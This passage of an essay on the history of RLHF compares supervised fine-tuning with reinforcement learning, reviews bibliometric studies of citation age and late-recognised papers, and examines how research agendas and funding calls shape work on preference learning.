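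This compares supervised learning with RLHF in two deployed models from the same company, but the models may also have been trained on different data. OpenAI warned in its index that it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time. Scale was also supplying OpenAI with the human feedback for the new model, and had an interest in showing that the feedback helped.

### What OpenAI disclosed about ChatGPT

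OpenAI says it trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning. It started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, and for the supervised stage it mixed the trainers' conversations with the InstructGPT data, converted to dialogue. Its announcement of ChatGPT doesn't give the number of conversations, rankings or trainers, and doesn't compare the model before and after reinforcement learning.

It does describe what went wrong in each stage. Supervised training can mislead the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but trainers write answers from their own knowledge. If a trainer fills in a date the model has never learned, the model may learn to state dates it doesn't know. Reinforcement learning had no "source of truth" to correct this. It also made the model verbose, because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. This fits what Scale found in text-davinci-003.

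Participants in a LessWrong discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* disagreed about whether OpenAI could have skipped the second stage, RLHF, and done as well with supervised training on good dialogues. The person who doubted this argued that RLHF can be aimed at a wider range of goals, and that good dialogues would have been much more painful to produce. They also argued that supervised training would have given OpenAI less control over details, including whether the model said controversial things, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. These points are sensible, but neither side had the numbers to settle the question, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't include them.

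### Later tests of how much demonstrations can do

LIMA, a 2023 language model, became the best-known case for the supervised stage. According to *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), it showed that 1,000 carefully chosen instruction-answer pairs were enough to align a language model. It also popularized the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mostly teaches it a style of answering.

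Later work supports about half of this. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that separated out the stylistic part of what an aligned model had learned and added only that part to a base model. This was enough to make the base model safer and less toxic, but left a gap on tasks that demand more knowledge. The hypothesis may also concern a different kind of ability from the one people now train for. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* reports that reasoning is less superficial than earlier findings on alignment suggest.

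In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions rather than their skills. They fine-tuned four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on 11 contested topics, while another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised one model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and nearly all of the increase came in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, made its answers more supportive instead, though neither dataset was designed to teach a view on immigration.

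Bhatia and colleagues then applied PPO, DPO and SIMPO, a simplified relative of DPO, using two popular sets of comparisons. They describe the resulting changes as minimal, which slightly overstates their case, since SIMPO raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points and PPO by 20. Still, the first stage generally did more to set the models' opinions. This is partly because the preferred and rejected answers in these sets differed mostly in length, tone and style, so the training gave the models little information about values.

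To test that explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built comparisons in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO now changed the models' opinions substantially, most of all where it reinforced what supervised fine-tuning had already taught. PPO still barely changed them. Its objective penalizes drifting away from the supervised model, and opinions shifted more when the team weakened that penalty. In the standard form of RLHF, then, supervised fine-tuning has a lasting effect by design. They also cite a 2026 post by Josh Engels and others that reports a similar pattern for safety in Gemini, Google's family of models, which bears more directly on deployed systems than experiments on small open models can.

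Better demonstrations may also fix the fault that OpenAI blamed on supervised training. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) fine-tuned an open model, OLMo 3, on answers adapted to what the model already knew. On one test of factual accuracy, the resulting model beat every version that OLMo's developers had released, including those trained further with DPO and reinforcement learning. Those later stages had helped too, but the result suggests that some of the improvement people attribute to them comes from making up for poor data in supervised fine-tuning.

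### When reinforcement learning does better

The opposite case rests largely on a slogan, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes," from a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. Models trained on examples did well on similar problems but struggled when the problems changed, while models trained by reinforcement learning handled the changes better. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) extends the finding to legal translation, where reinforcement learning consistently performed better.

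Most of this research uses rewards computed by checking answers, without human judgement, so it tests the reinforcement learning in RLHF but not the human feedback. A reward model trained on human feedback can be wrong in ways that an arithmetic check can't, and there is no single correct answer to check an essay against.

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" needs qualifying even for reasoning tasks. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained for a relatively short time, and that other comparisons used small or early base models, or examples of uneven quality. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning had been getting more data than supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning.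 Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those twelve from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct answer per problem did about as well in mathematics but worse on the other tasks.

Reinforcement learning, however, had sampled eight answers to each problem. When Hou and colleagues gave supervised fine-tuning the same number of correct answers, about 39,000, most of the gap closed. The gap disappeared when they also added 98,000 answers with wrong conclusions to match the total number sampled. They suspect that the wrong answers helped because many contained sound intermediate steps. With the best mixture of sources, supervised fine-tuning outperformed reinforcement learning.

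That mixture took 90% of its answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that a model can gain the benefits of reinforcement learning by imitating a model trained with it, but not that reinforcement learning was unnecessary. The same doubt applies to text-davinci-002. The imbalance that Hou and colleagues corrected also resembles the one in InstructGPT, where the reinforcement learning stage had about twenty times as many customer prompts as the demonstrations. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the InstructGPT comparison with the original data.

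Reinforcement learning also depends on supervised training. In the experiments in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning led to good generalization only if the model had first had enough supervised training. The improvement came rather suddenly, after about 2,000 steps. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), concludes that supervised training followed by reinforcement learning typically gives the best reported results when a reliable reward model is available.

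Developers who publish their methods seem to agree that supervised fine-tuning matters. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, describes it as the stage that "sets the floor RL builds on". Its 9 million fine-tuning examples, nearly 700 times the number of prompts with demonstrations in OpenAI's InstructGPT, all come from public datasets, with no paid new human annotation. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, calls this kind of training extremely powerful and says it can be "looked down upon because it is not flashy". This is one teacher's impression, but that teacher has good reason to think well of RLHF.

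### RLHF's share of the credit

The evidence suggests that RLHF deserves a substantial share of the credit for the InstructGPT models in the paper. Contractors preferred the final model to the supervised one by nearly three to one, and the difference in prompts seems unlikely to explain all of that. RLHF deserves no direct credit for the models that OpenAI's customers used through most of 2022, which could have benefited from it only by imitating the outputs of other models.

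It is still unclear which technique made ChatGPT work. The finished model's win rate against its own supervised version would help a great deal in answering this, as would the number of dialogues that trainers wrote. Even with both figures, part of ChatGPT's success could be explained by other differences from InstructGPT, because it had a newer base model, held conversations, and was free to use.

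There is stronger evidence that the models worked because of good examples combined with people's judgements of model outputs, a broader explanation than RLHF. OpenAI used labelers' ratings to select training data for text-davinci-002 and trainers' rankings in training ChatGPT. A history of what made these models work would therefore have to include research on learning by imitation. For example, the 2019 dialogue system by Hancock and colleagues learned from the replies people said it should have given, which is closer to how text-davinci-002 was trained than the 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games are.

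## What citation counts show about forgotten work

Six reference lists show what a few teams chose to cite. Citation databases cover nearly everyone else, and researchers have used them to measure how quickly whole fields stop citing older work. If language researchers in general were citing fewer old papers by 2022, the absence of TAMER and Akrour's work from papers on RLHF may need no special explanation.

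### How quickly language research stops citing a paper

In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) collected the references of 71,568 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on natural language processing (NLP). About 62% of the cited papers came from the previous five years, and only about 17% were more than ten years old. Papers typically received the largest share of their citations in the year after publication, and the rate then halved about every four years.

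TAMER dates from 2009. By this rough estimate, an average paper of that age would have been twelve years past its peak when InstructGPT appeared in 2022, and cited at an eighth of its peak rate. An average paper from 2017 would still have been cited at half its peak rate. Ageing therefore explains some of the difference in how often people cite TAMER and work from 2017, although TAMER belongs to robotics and agent research, where papers may age more slowly.

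In NLP papers, the share of references at least ten years old rose to an all-time high of about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% by 2021. Singh and colleagues attribute the fall largely to the arrival of deep neural networks, and later of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They also found that the most highly cited papers of the last decade drew their references from the narrowest range of years, which was not the case in the 1990s. They suspect that these papers encouraged others to cite recent work. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the most popular topics were also the newest.

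The team defines "citational amnesia" as the tendency not to cite enough relevant good work from the past. It concedes that nobody can measure this directly, because only an expert can judge what is enough, relevant or good. The team measured the age of references instead, so its results can only suggest amnesia.

### Forgetting or growth

In *On Forgetting to Cite Older Papers*, Bollmann and Elliott (2020) extracted references directly from 8,722 NLP papers and found that the mean age of a cited paper fell from 7.69 years in 2013 to 5.53 in 2019. The fall is not in doubt, but people dispute whether it reflects a bad habit of NLP researchers or a normal consequence of a field's growth.

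Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, argue that references in NLP papers have become younger because the field has grown. They examined about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields, posted between 2013 and 2022. The mean age of references fell by 44% in NLP, 59% in general artificial intelligence, 38% in computer vision and 30% in machine learning. In four other areas of computer science it fell by an average of only 4%, and in fields outside computer science it rose by 4%. The fields whose references became younger were also the ones growing fastest, and NLP submissions rose about 32-fold over the decade. They reason that if a field now produces in one year what used to take five, a five-year-old paper is effectively older than its date suggests.

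When a field grows faster, its references can become much younger even if researchers are just as willing to cite old work. Suppose a field's output grows by a constant percentage every year, and researchers pick their references at random from everything published in earlier years. With growth rate g, the mean age of a reference is (1 + g) ÷ g years, which is 11 years at 10% growth and about 4.3 at 30%. The higher rate is realistic. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) found in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* that the number of papers at five leading AI conferences grew by an average of 29.9% a year from 2017 to 2025. Real researchers don't choose at random, and their field has not always grown this fast, so we can't use the calculation to work out what the right citation age would be.

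Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Citation Amnesia*, disagree with Nguyen and Eger. They sampled 1% of the papers in each of 20 fields from a database of about 240 million, and separately examined NLP and machine learning. They report declines from earlier peaks of 12.8% in NLP and 5.5% in machine learning. (They describe these as falls in citation age in their summary, but as falls in the share of citations to works more than ten years old in their results section.) They also report declines of 4.6% in linguistics and 2.8% in mathematics, and the start of a decline in psychology and sociology. On this evidence, the trend extends well beyond AI, though it is strongest there.

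To rule out growth as the cause, Wahle and colleagues divided each field's mean citation age by the logarithm of its number of papers. The adjusted figure for NLP still fell, by 10.4%. But this adjustment can't rule out growth, because it makes a growing field appear to cite newer work even when its citation habits haven't changed. If a field grows from 1,000 to 10,000 papers a year while the mean age of its references stays at ten years, the logarithm rises by a third, so the adjusted age falls by a quarter.

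Their other check gave mixed results. In NLP, the number of papers and the age of references were only weakly correlated over the whole period (0.19). In computer science between 2010 and 2020, the correlation was −0.54, so references tended to be younger in years with more papers, as Nguyen and Eger would predict. Growth probably explains a good part of the decline in AI. It's a less obvious explanation for psychology or linguistics, and nobody has yet cleanly separated its effect from that of changes in taste.

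Errors in the databases make citation counts somewhat uncertain. When Nguyen and Eger compared a sample of reference lists with the original papers, they found missing and wrongly assigned references, which seemed to affect older publications more. They expect such errors to cancel out in large averages, but the errors might not cancel out in the count for a single paper from 2009.

### A smaller share of a larger total

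The share of citations that go to old papers can fall even if people cite those papers as often as before. In Bollmann and Elliott's sample, the average paper from 2019 cited about as many works at least 15 years old as the average paper from 2010. Reference lists had grown longer, and nearly all the additional references were to papers no more than three years old. Since there were also far more papers by 2019, the total number of citations to old work must have risen.

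The figures from Singh and colleagues are slightly less favourable to old work but support the same conclusion. References per paper rose by about 42% between 2014 and 2021, while the share at least ten years old fell from 30% to 17.5%. A paper with 20 references in 2014 would have had about six old ones, and its counterpart in 2021 would have had about five out of 28. Total citations to old work still rose if the number of papers grew by more than about a fifth, which it surely did. The main ACL conference alone accepted 357 papers in 2017 and 1,849 in 2021, according to Khanbayov and Kurban.

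Older work as a group gained citations while its share of all citations fell, but we can't assume that any particular old paper gained citations. Bollmann and Elliott found that citations to old work increasingly went to the same papers, and concluded that the variety of old work being cited had shrunk. Some of this repetition would occur anyway, because a larger set of citations will include the same papers more often. Still, the old papers cited most in 2019 presented very general tools. The top two were BLEU (250 citations) and ROUGE (117), which automatically score translations and summaries.

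The fourth, with 83 citations, is more interesting for the history of learning from feedback. It is Ronald Williams's 1992 paper on a basic algorithm for reinforcement learning, which no paper in the sample cited before 2016. Language researchers most likely rediscovered it because they began to train models with rewards and needed the algorithm, not because they were reading more widely in the past. An old paper can return to use this way even if textbooks have said little about it. In every year after 2010, more than half of the citations to old papers went to works that no paper in the sample had cited in 2010, so the set of old papers a field cites can change a good deal within a few years.

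### What a citation records

A citation count gives every citation the same weight, although people cite for different reasons. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, sorted about 64,000 citing passages from 1,746 NLP papers with the help of a language model, whose labels agreed moderately well with those of human annotators. About 60% of the passages only mentioned the earlier work, 21% used it as support, and 19% contrasted it with the new paper or disagreed with it. A high count may therefore consist mostly of passing mentions by people who never read past the abstract. Later RLHF papers, for instance, continued to cite the dialogue system by Hancock and colleagues but stopped describing what made it different.

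Citation counts understate the use of any method that companies adopt without writing a paper about it. For example, OpenAI disclosed in an index entry how it had trained text-davinci-002, which added nothing to the citation counts of earlier research on imitation.

A low count is even harder to interpret. Researchers may have overlooked the method, or they may have tried it without success and published nothing. They may also have judged in advance that it would cost too much, as Christiano and colleagues did with live human reward. All three explanations would produce the same few citations a year, but they have different implications for whether the method deserves new work. Telling them apart requires reading the papers that contrast the method with another and running the experiments that nobody has run.

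### When language models choose the references

People now use language models to help write related-work sections. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, took papers from four AI conferences, removed the names from the in-text citations, and asked models to suggest the missing references from memory. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 suggested references remarkably similar to those the human authors had chosen, but favoured highly cited papers more strongly. This difference remained after the team controlled for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors.

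Liu and colleagues found that the size of this bias towards famous work depends on what the citation is for. They hid one citing sentence at a time and had six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, write a replacement with the same number of references. The bias was strongest in supporting citations, where some models picked papers with around four times as many citations as the ones people had picked. It was much weaker in contrasting citations, where two models picked less-cited papers than people did. The models also wrote fewer contrasting citations, about 11% to 17% of their total, compared with 19% for people. Web search barely changed GPT-5.1's tendency towards a warmer tone.

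If this holds for writing on preference learning, a model asked for the source of RLHF will usually cite the 2017 paper and rarely the smaller studies whose approach it followed. The model may also leave out the explanation a human author would have given of how interactive shaping differs. Nobody has tested this for preference learning, though it would be easy to do.

Researchers disagree about whether models favor older or newer papers. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) says Algaba and colleagues found a preference for more recent papers, whereas Liu and colleagues found a preference for older ones. For contrasting citations, the models in Liu's study chose papers between 1.6 and 3.3 years older than people did. The pattern persisted when the team considered only papers that could have been in the models' training data, so the lack of later papers in that data could explain only part of it.

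The models tend to choose papers that are already famous, but they might still widen a reading list because they have no collaborators to favor. Among the human citations that Liu and colleagues could trace through a co-authorship network, between 7% and 10% went to the citing authors themselves or their direct collaborators. For the models, the figure was at most 1.6%. The teams behind the main RLHF papers shared several members, so some of their preference for the 2017 paper may come from this ordinary habit of citing one's own circle.

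### Where alignment research kept the older threads

Averages for a whole field can't show what happened to work on demonstrations or live approval. The nearest thing to a citation map of preference learning is *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's researchers started from a map that groups papers by their citation links. They searched it for terms such as "human feedback" and "inverse reinforcement learning", then read titles and abstracts to decide which groups to keep.

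Three groups of papers dealt substantially with reward learning, in which a system learns what its goal should be. The largest had 2,252 papers, mostly about robots learning from demonstrations. The second had 1,352 and covered inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback and demonstrations. The third had 435 papers on ways for people to train robots, including teaching and feedback, and was the closest match to interactive shaping. All three were part of research on human-robot interaction. The most cited works were a 2009 survey of robot learning from demonstration and two early papers on inverse reinforcement learning, by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng (2004) and by Ng and Russell (2000).

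Toner and Acharya used the map as it stood before August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Anyone following citations into reward learning then would have first found work on demonstrations. Robotics researchers cited this work heavily, so it had not been forgotten, but the language papers that led to InstructGPT cited other work.

The map has weaknesses. Toner and Acharya were unsure whether to count learning from demonstrations at all, since much of it copies behaviour without learning a goal. Their main text estimates that 81% of the second group was relevant, but an appendix gives 56%. They also warn that reward learning based on deep reinforcement learning, such as the 2017 paper, may have ended up in another group. So the map shows that the older threads were active, but not how they compared with the line leading to RLHF.

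In June 2022, another team found a similar division using a different method. For *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022), they gathered 707 research papers and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish informally. They converted each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used an algorithm to sort the texts into five clusters, none of which they labelled RLHF. One cluster, "agent alignment", concerned systems that act in an environment and usually learn by reinforcement. Its most prolific writers included Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, who had all worked on learning goals from people. Another, "tool alignment", concerned systems that turn an input into an output, typically large language models.

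*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) later used the same scheme, putting reward learning under agents and the alignment of language models under tools. The scheme is limited evidence, because the algorithm returns as many clusters as the user requests, and Kirchner and colleagues chose the labels after looking at who had written what. But together with the CSET map, it suggests that work on robots and language had separated before ChatGPT existed. Histories written after ChatGPT can't have caused that separation, though they may have helped preserve it.

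Divisions between research communities can last. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two camps. About 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the camps, whose aims are closely related. The study examined co-authorship instead of citations, partly because Roytburg and Miller consider citations a noisy sign of influence. Their sample has no robotics conferences, so we can't use it to judge whether language researchers and the people who built TAMER were equally divided.

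Topic counts after 2022 are uninformative about RLHF. Khanbayov and Kurban extracted keywords from 80,814 conference papers published between 2017 and 2025. Papers with "language model" among their keywords numbered fewer than 340 a year until 2022 and reached 3,720 in 2025. Reinforcement learning grew without such a jump, from about 138 papers to 1,202. Because the conferences grew eightfold, its share of papers rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that RLHF and related methods may have driven some of the recent growth in reinforcement learning, but they didn't count RLHF separately, so this remains a guess.

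They also give advice that would work against older lines of research. To predict which topics are about to surge, they look for those that first appeared within the last three years, are growing fast, and have spread to several conferences, and they recommend the same test to researchers choosing a direction. When they applied it to data up to 2022, it identified 19 of the 30 topics that went on to at least triple and wrongly flagged 52 others. The 11 it missed included interpretability, the study of how models work internally, which grew 4.4-fold but was too old to qualify. A revival of interactive shaping would fail the test for the same reason, however quickly it grew.

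### Papers that wake up late

None of these studies gives yearly citation counts for TAMER, COACH, the papers by Akrour and Wilson, or the 2017 paper. Such counts could show whether any of the older papers had begun to be cited more after years of neglect. Bibliometricians call such a paper a sleeping beauty, and *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) introduced a coefficient to measure this pattern.

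They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. The line represents steady growth. A paper that sleeps and then wakes stays far below the line for most of the period. The coefficient, B, adds up the yearly gaps, each divided by that year's citations:

B = sum, from year 0 to the peak year, of (line − citations) ÷ max(1, citations)

The divisor is max(1, citations), which avoids division by zero in years when nobody cited the paper. Dividing by citations also gives a gap more weight in years when the paper had few citations.

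Here is a worked example. The paper and all its numbers are invented.

| Years since publication | Citations | Line | Gap | Gap ÷ citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 7, so B is 7. Ke and colleagues date the awakening to the year the paper's citations are furthest from the line, which here is year 3. If its citations had risen steadily along the line, B would be 0.

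Now suppose the invented field published 1,000 papers in each of the first four years, 2,500 in the fifth and 6,000 in the sixth. The paper received two citations per thousand papers in every year. B is 0 when calculated from these rates, so the paper no longer shows an awakening. In a field growing as fast as AI, raw counts could make many old papers look rediscovered even though their share of attention had not changed.

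This does not undermine the extreme cases that Ke and colleagues found among 22 million papers. When they randomly shuffled the citations between physics papers while preserving their order in time, no paper scored above 30. A real physics paper from 1951, which drew few citations until 1994, scored 1,722. But a score of 7 would mean very little. They found a continuous range of scores, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Many of the top cases drew few citations for more than 50 years, while TAMER is 17 years old. More encouragingly for methods from robotics, the papers with the highest scores tended to become important in a different discipline from the one in which they were first published.

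Late recognition is uncommon. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) reports that about one in a thousand medical papers with few or no citations in their first five years later becomes a sleeping beauty. This is only a rough guide to TAMER's chances of late recognition, because the paper uses a stricter definition than a continuous score and TAMER may never have been cited so little.

The coefficient also can't identify a neglected paper that deserves more attention. A paper cited twice every year since publication has a B of 0, whether it describes a dead end or an excellent idea that nobody has tried at scale. B rises only after people start citing the paper more often, when they no longer need the coefficient to find it.

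Yearly counts would be more useful for dating the neglect, but someone would have to separate them by the citing paper's field and divide them by the number of papers that field published that year. If language researchers had never cited TAMER much, or had stopped before 2022, histories built around ChatGPT could not have started the neglect. If they had cited it steadily until 2022 and then stopped, while robotics researchers continued, those histories would be a more plausible cause, but so would the sudden usefulness of RLHF.

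## How far the standard history steers research choices

Suppose a student reads a history of RLHF that runs from the 2017 paper to ChatGPT, then spends a doctorate on reward models. According to the influence claim, reading the history contributed to that choice. But the student may have chosen reward models because they work, because a supervisor uses them, or because companies hire people who understand them. The success of reward models would also explain why the history gives them so much space. To support the influence claim, we need evidence that people would choose differently after reading a different history.

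### What participants say about their choices

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano explained why he had worked on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to evaluate a system's actions and for developers to train it towards the actions people rated highly, an idea he had first written about in 2015. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, since people can't always judge the consequences of an action, and he wanted to work on remedies. But the remedies also required systems to learn from expensive human judgements, which most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 considered impractical. He worked on RLHF partly to show that it could be done, so that people would start on the harder problems.

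Christiano therefore chose the method years before anyone could write a history around its success. He also had a technical reason for passing over some older work, including much of inverse reinforcement learning, because he thinks it mainly saves data. He wrote this from memory, while answering critics who thought RLHF research had done harm, but the dates of the papers fit his account.

He wrote that researchers should reject a "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, which a reader might take from a success-centered history. He later added that people overestimate how much RLHF changes a system's behaviour compared with other ways of training it.

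Ouyang and colleagues came closer to using history to argue for a research agenda. They wrote that alignment research had "historically been rather abstract", consisting of theory, small synthetic problems and models trained on public language datasets. They presented InstructGPT as validating alignment techniques in a product with real customers. They also judged that, for their customers' tasks, investing in aligning existing models was at the time more cost-effective than training larger ones.

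The standard history ranks earlier research by how close it came to a commercial product, so work with simulated agents ranks low even where its ideas were good. A reader who accepted this ranking would have a reason to follow up on InstructGPT rather than TAMER. We can't tell from the paper how many readers made that choice.

One researcher's note from that time, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, calls InstructGPT the culmination of a series of papers that began in 2017, then suggests further work on reward models, reinforcement learning algorithms and conflicting feedback. These suggestions all start from RLHF, as we would expect if the standard history steers research choices. But the writer attributes their excitement to a result, that InstructGPT matched a model with about 100 times as many parameters. The note also proposes separating the effect of the algorithm from that of the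 human data, which suggests that the writer does not assume RLHF deserves the credit.

### Courses, shared data and baselines

A history could affect research through the courses students take, the data and code people share, the existing methods reviewers expect new ones to beat, and the calls for proposals funders publish.

The course that accompanies Lambert's textbook is a recent example of the first route. Students who read the book during the course learn the book's ChatGPT-centred history, though the lectures also present supervised fine-tuning favourably. Nobody has published figures on what the students went on to study.

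Shared data affects what researchers find. In 2025, Bhatia and colleagues found that DPO changed models' opinions substantially only after they replaced two popular preference datasets with their own. A researcher who relied on the popular datasets could have drawn the wrong conclusion about preference training, even if they had never read a history of it.

Public data favours the use of fine-tuning examples as well as comparisons, since Rufus-Air's fine-tuning examples also came from public datasets. Live approval is at more of a disadvantage because a trainer's reactions depend on what one agent was doing at one moment, so they are harder to reuse for another agent.

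Researchers have also come to judge other methods against RLHF. Arb Research's annual guide to the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), has an entry on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. According to that entry, the plan begins with finding techniques that "do better than RLHF" at supervising more capable systems. It's reasonable to ask a new method to beat the one people use, but this is a hard test for an old method, whose first modern version would have to compete with years of engineering on RLHF. The entry describes researchers' own aims, so it is only indirect evidence of what reviewers demand.

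### The older threads in agendas and funding calls

The *Shallow review* links to about 800 items. Its staffing figures are rough because its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. The largest group has more than 500 full-time workers and adjusts models by optimizing their output. Arb Research lists 16 recent pieces of work on doing this after pretraining, and six of them mention preferences or RLHF in their titles. One of the six argues that refining the training labels matters more than preference optimization.

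Demonstrations appear elsewhere in the review, mostly under other names. One entry covers assistance games, which the 2017 paper called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Another, with an estimated 20 to 70 workers, mentions "provable inverse reward learning", and a third includes a paper arguing that imitation learning is probably safe. Critique appears as debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge, and as models criticizing their own work. The method closest to interactive shaping is Google DeepMind's MONA, which trains an agent to be short-sighted while an overseer with a longer view approves its steps.

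Funders' calls cover less of the older work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme, in July 2025. It published lists of research questions for several disciplines, and those closest to preference learning are *Cognitive Science*, *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* and *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*.

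| Agenda or review | Demonstrations | Live approval | Critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arb Research | Assistance games, inverse reward learning, imitation learning | Approval of an agent's steps (MONA) | Debate, self-critique |
| UK AISI, cognitive science | – | – | AI assistants for raters, debate |
| UK AISI, post-training | – | – | Debate, as one way to oversee stronger models |
| UK AISI, reinforcement learning | – | – | Debate, games between a prover and a verifier |

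The purpose of critique has changed in these lists. Ziegler and colleagues wanted people to describe what was wrong with a summary so that a model could learn from the description. In debate, a model points out flaws in another model's argument to help a person judge it, and the training signal is still the person's judgement.

There may be a good technical reason for the blanks. In its questions on human supervision, UK AISI assumes that people express preferences about a model's outputs and that the model knows more about the task than they do. A person who can't write a working program can't demonstrate one, but may still be able to choose between two programs with some help. Quick live reactions would probably be even less reliable than considered comparisons. The call therefore focuses on improving people's judgements, for instance by giving raters more time, letting them discuss a case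 first, or giving more weight to confident answers.

*Our priority research areas* also gives a simpler explanation for UK AISI's emphasis, which is that some topics have more detail than others mostly because of what "we or our collaborators have focused on to date". One of UK AISI's researchers, Geoffrey Irving, had joined OpenAI in 2017, intending to start with RLHF and go beyond it using debate. In 2018 he started the team that fine-tuned language models on human feedback. The sub-problems in the cognitive science call draw on a 2019 paper by Irving and Amanda Askell. Irving helped make the history, and his career explains the prominence of debate better than any textbook does.

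*Recommendations for technical AI safety research directions* likewise sorts into categories the answers that members of an Anthropic team gave when asked which problems they thought important. People who built RLHF and its successors now write research agendas, so those agendas would lean towards that work even if no one had written its history.

UK AISI tried to resist the field's habits. The Alignment Project says it deliberately chose areas the AI safety community underrates, and its calls also invited proposals on unlisted problems. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60, in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. One of the funded projects is "(Mis)aligned Preferences", led by the Stanford statistician John Duchi. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI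 Alignment Project awardees* describes it as a study of what data is needed for agents to reflect honest human preferences. That question at least leaves open whether comparisons are the right data.

Some funding restrictions came before ChatGPT. In April 2022, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended about $16.6 million for alignment projects. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records that the money was for work on deep learning. A project using Akrour's hand-written features wouldn't have qualified, but a deep learning version of the same idea could have.

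Researchers who look for neglected ideas don't necessarily return to old ones. The company AE Studio has about 15 people working on what it calls the "neglected approaches" approach, a search for overlooked methods that would make systems both safer and more capable. Arb Research lists three pieces of this work, which concern a model's representations of itself and others, a physics-inspired account of language models, and models' reports of subjective experience, and none of them revisits the older ideas of demonstrations, live approval or critique.

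Academic safety research still covered learning from demonstrations a year after ChatGPT. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, mainly peer-reviewed, from a search that ended in November 2023. They picked highly cited papers to represent each kind of risk. For lack of control over AI systems, they chose InstructGPT and a paper on imitation through inverse reinforcement learning.

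### Other explanations for the attention to RLHF

RLHF's good results could explain most of its popularity. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This gave laboratories an obvious reason to try the method, whatever they believed about its origins.

Companies may also have found RLHF more valuable than test scores suggested. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano's main critic pointed to Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in 2023. By one outsider's guess, Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The critic thought Sydney was economically unviable and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it. Another participant noted that a model's accuracy on ordinary tests may be a poor guide to how it will behave when thousands of people try to provoke it. If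 the guess about Sydney was right, this was a strong commercial reason to use RLHF. But it was only a guess, and Sydney, unlike ChatGPT, also searched the web.

Christiano thought other laboratories would eventually have adopted RLHF without his work, unless a cruder method worked equally well. He thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done "this or something else equally good". If he is right, a different history would have made little difference to the main line of research.

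Some alternatives needed better models. Christiano had expected debate, and methods that break a question into smaller ones, to give interesting results with Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He later said he had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude. UK AISI reports that positive results for debate beyond two turns have been hard to demonstrate even with frontier models. A laboratory that tried such methods in 2020 would have had good reason to give up. Its conclusion could now be out of date, but people who read a history that recorded only the successes would have no reason to check.

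### The turn to checkable rewards

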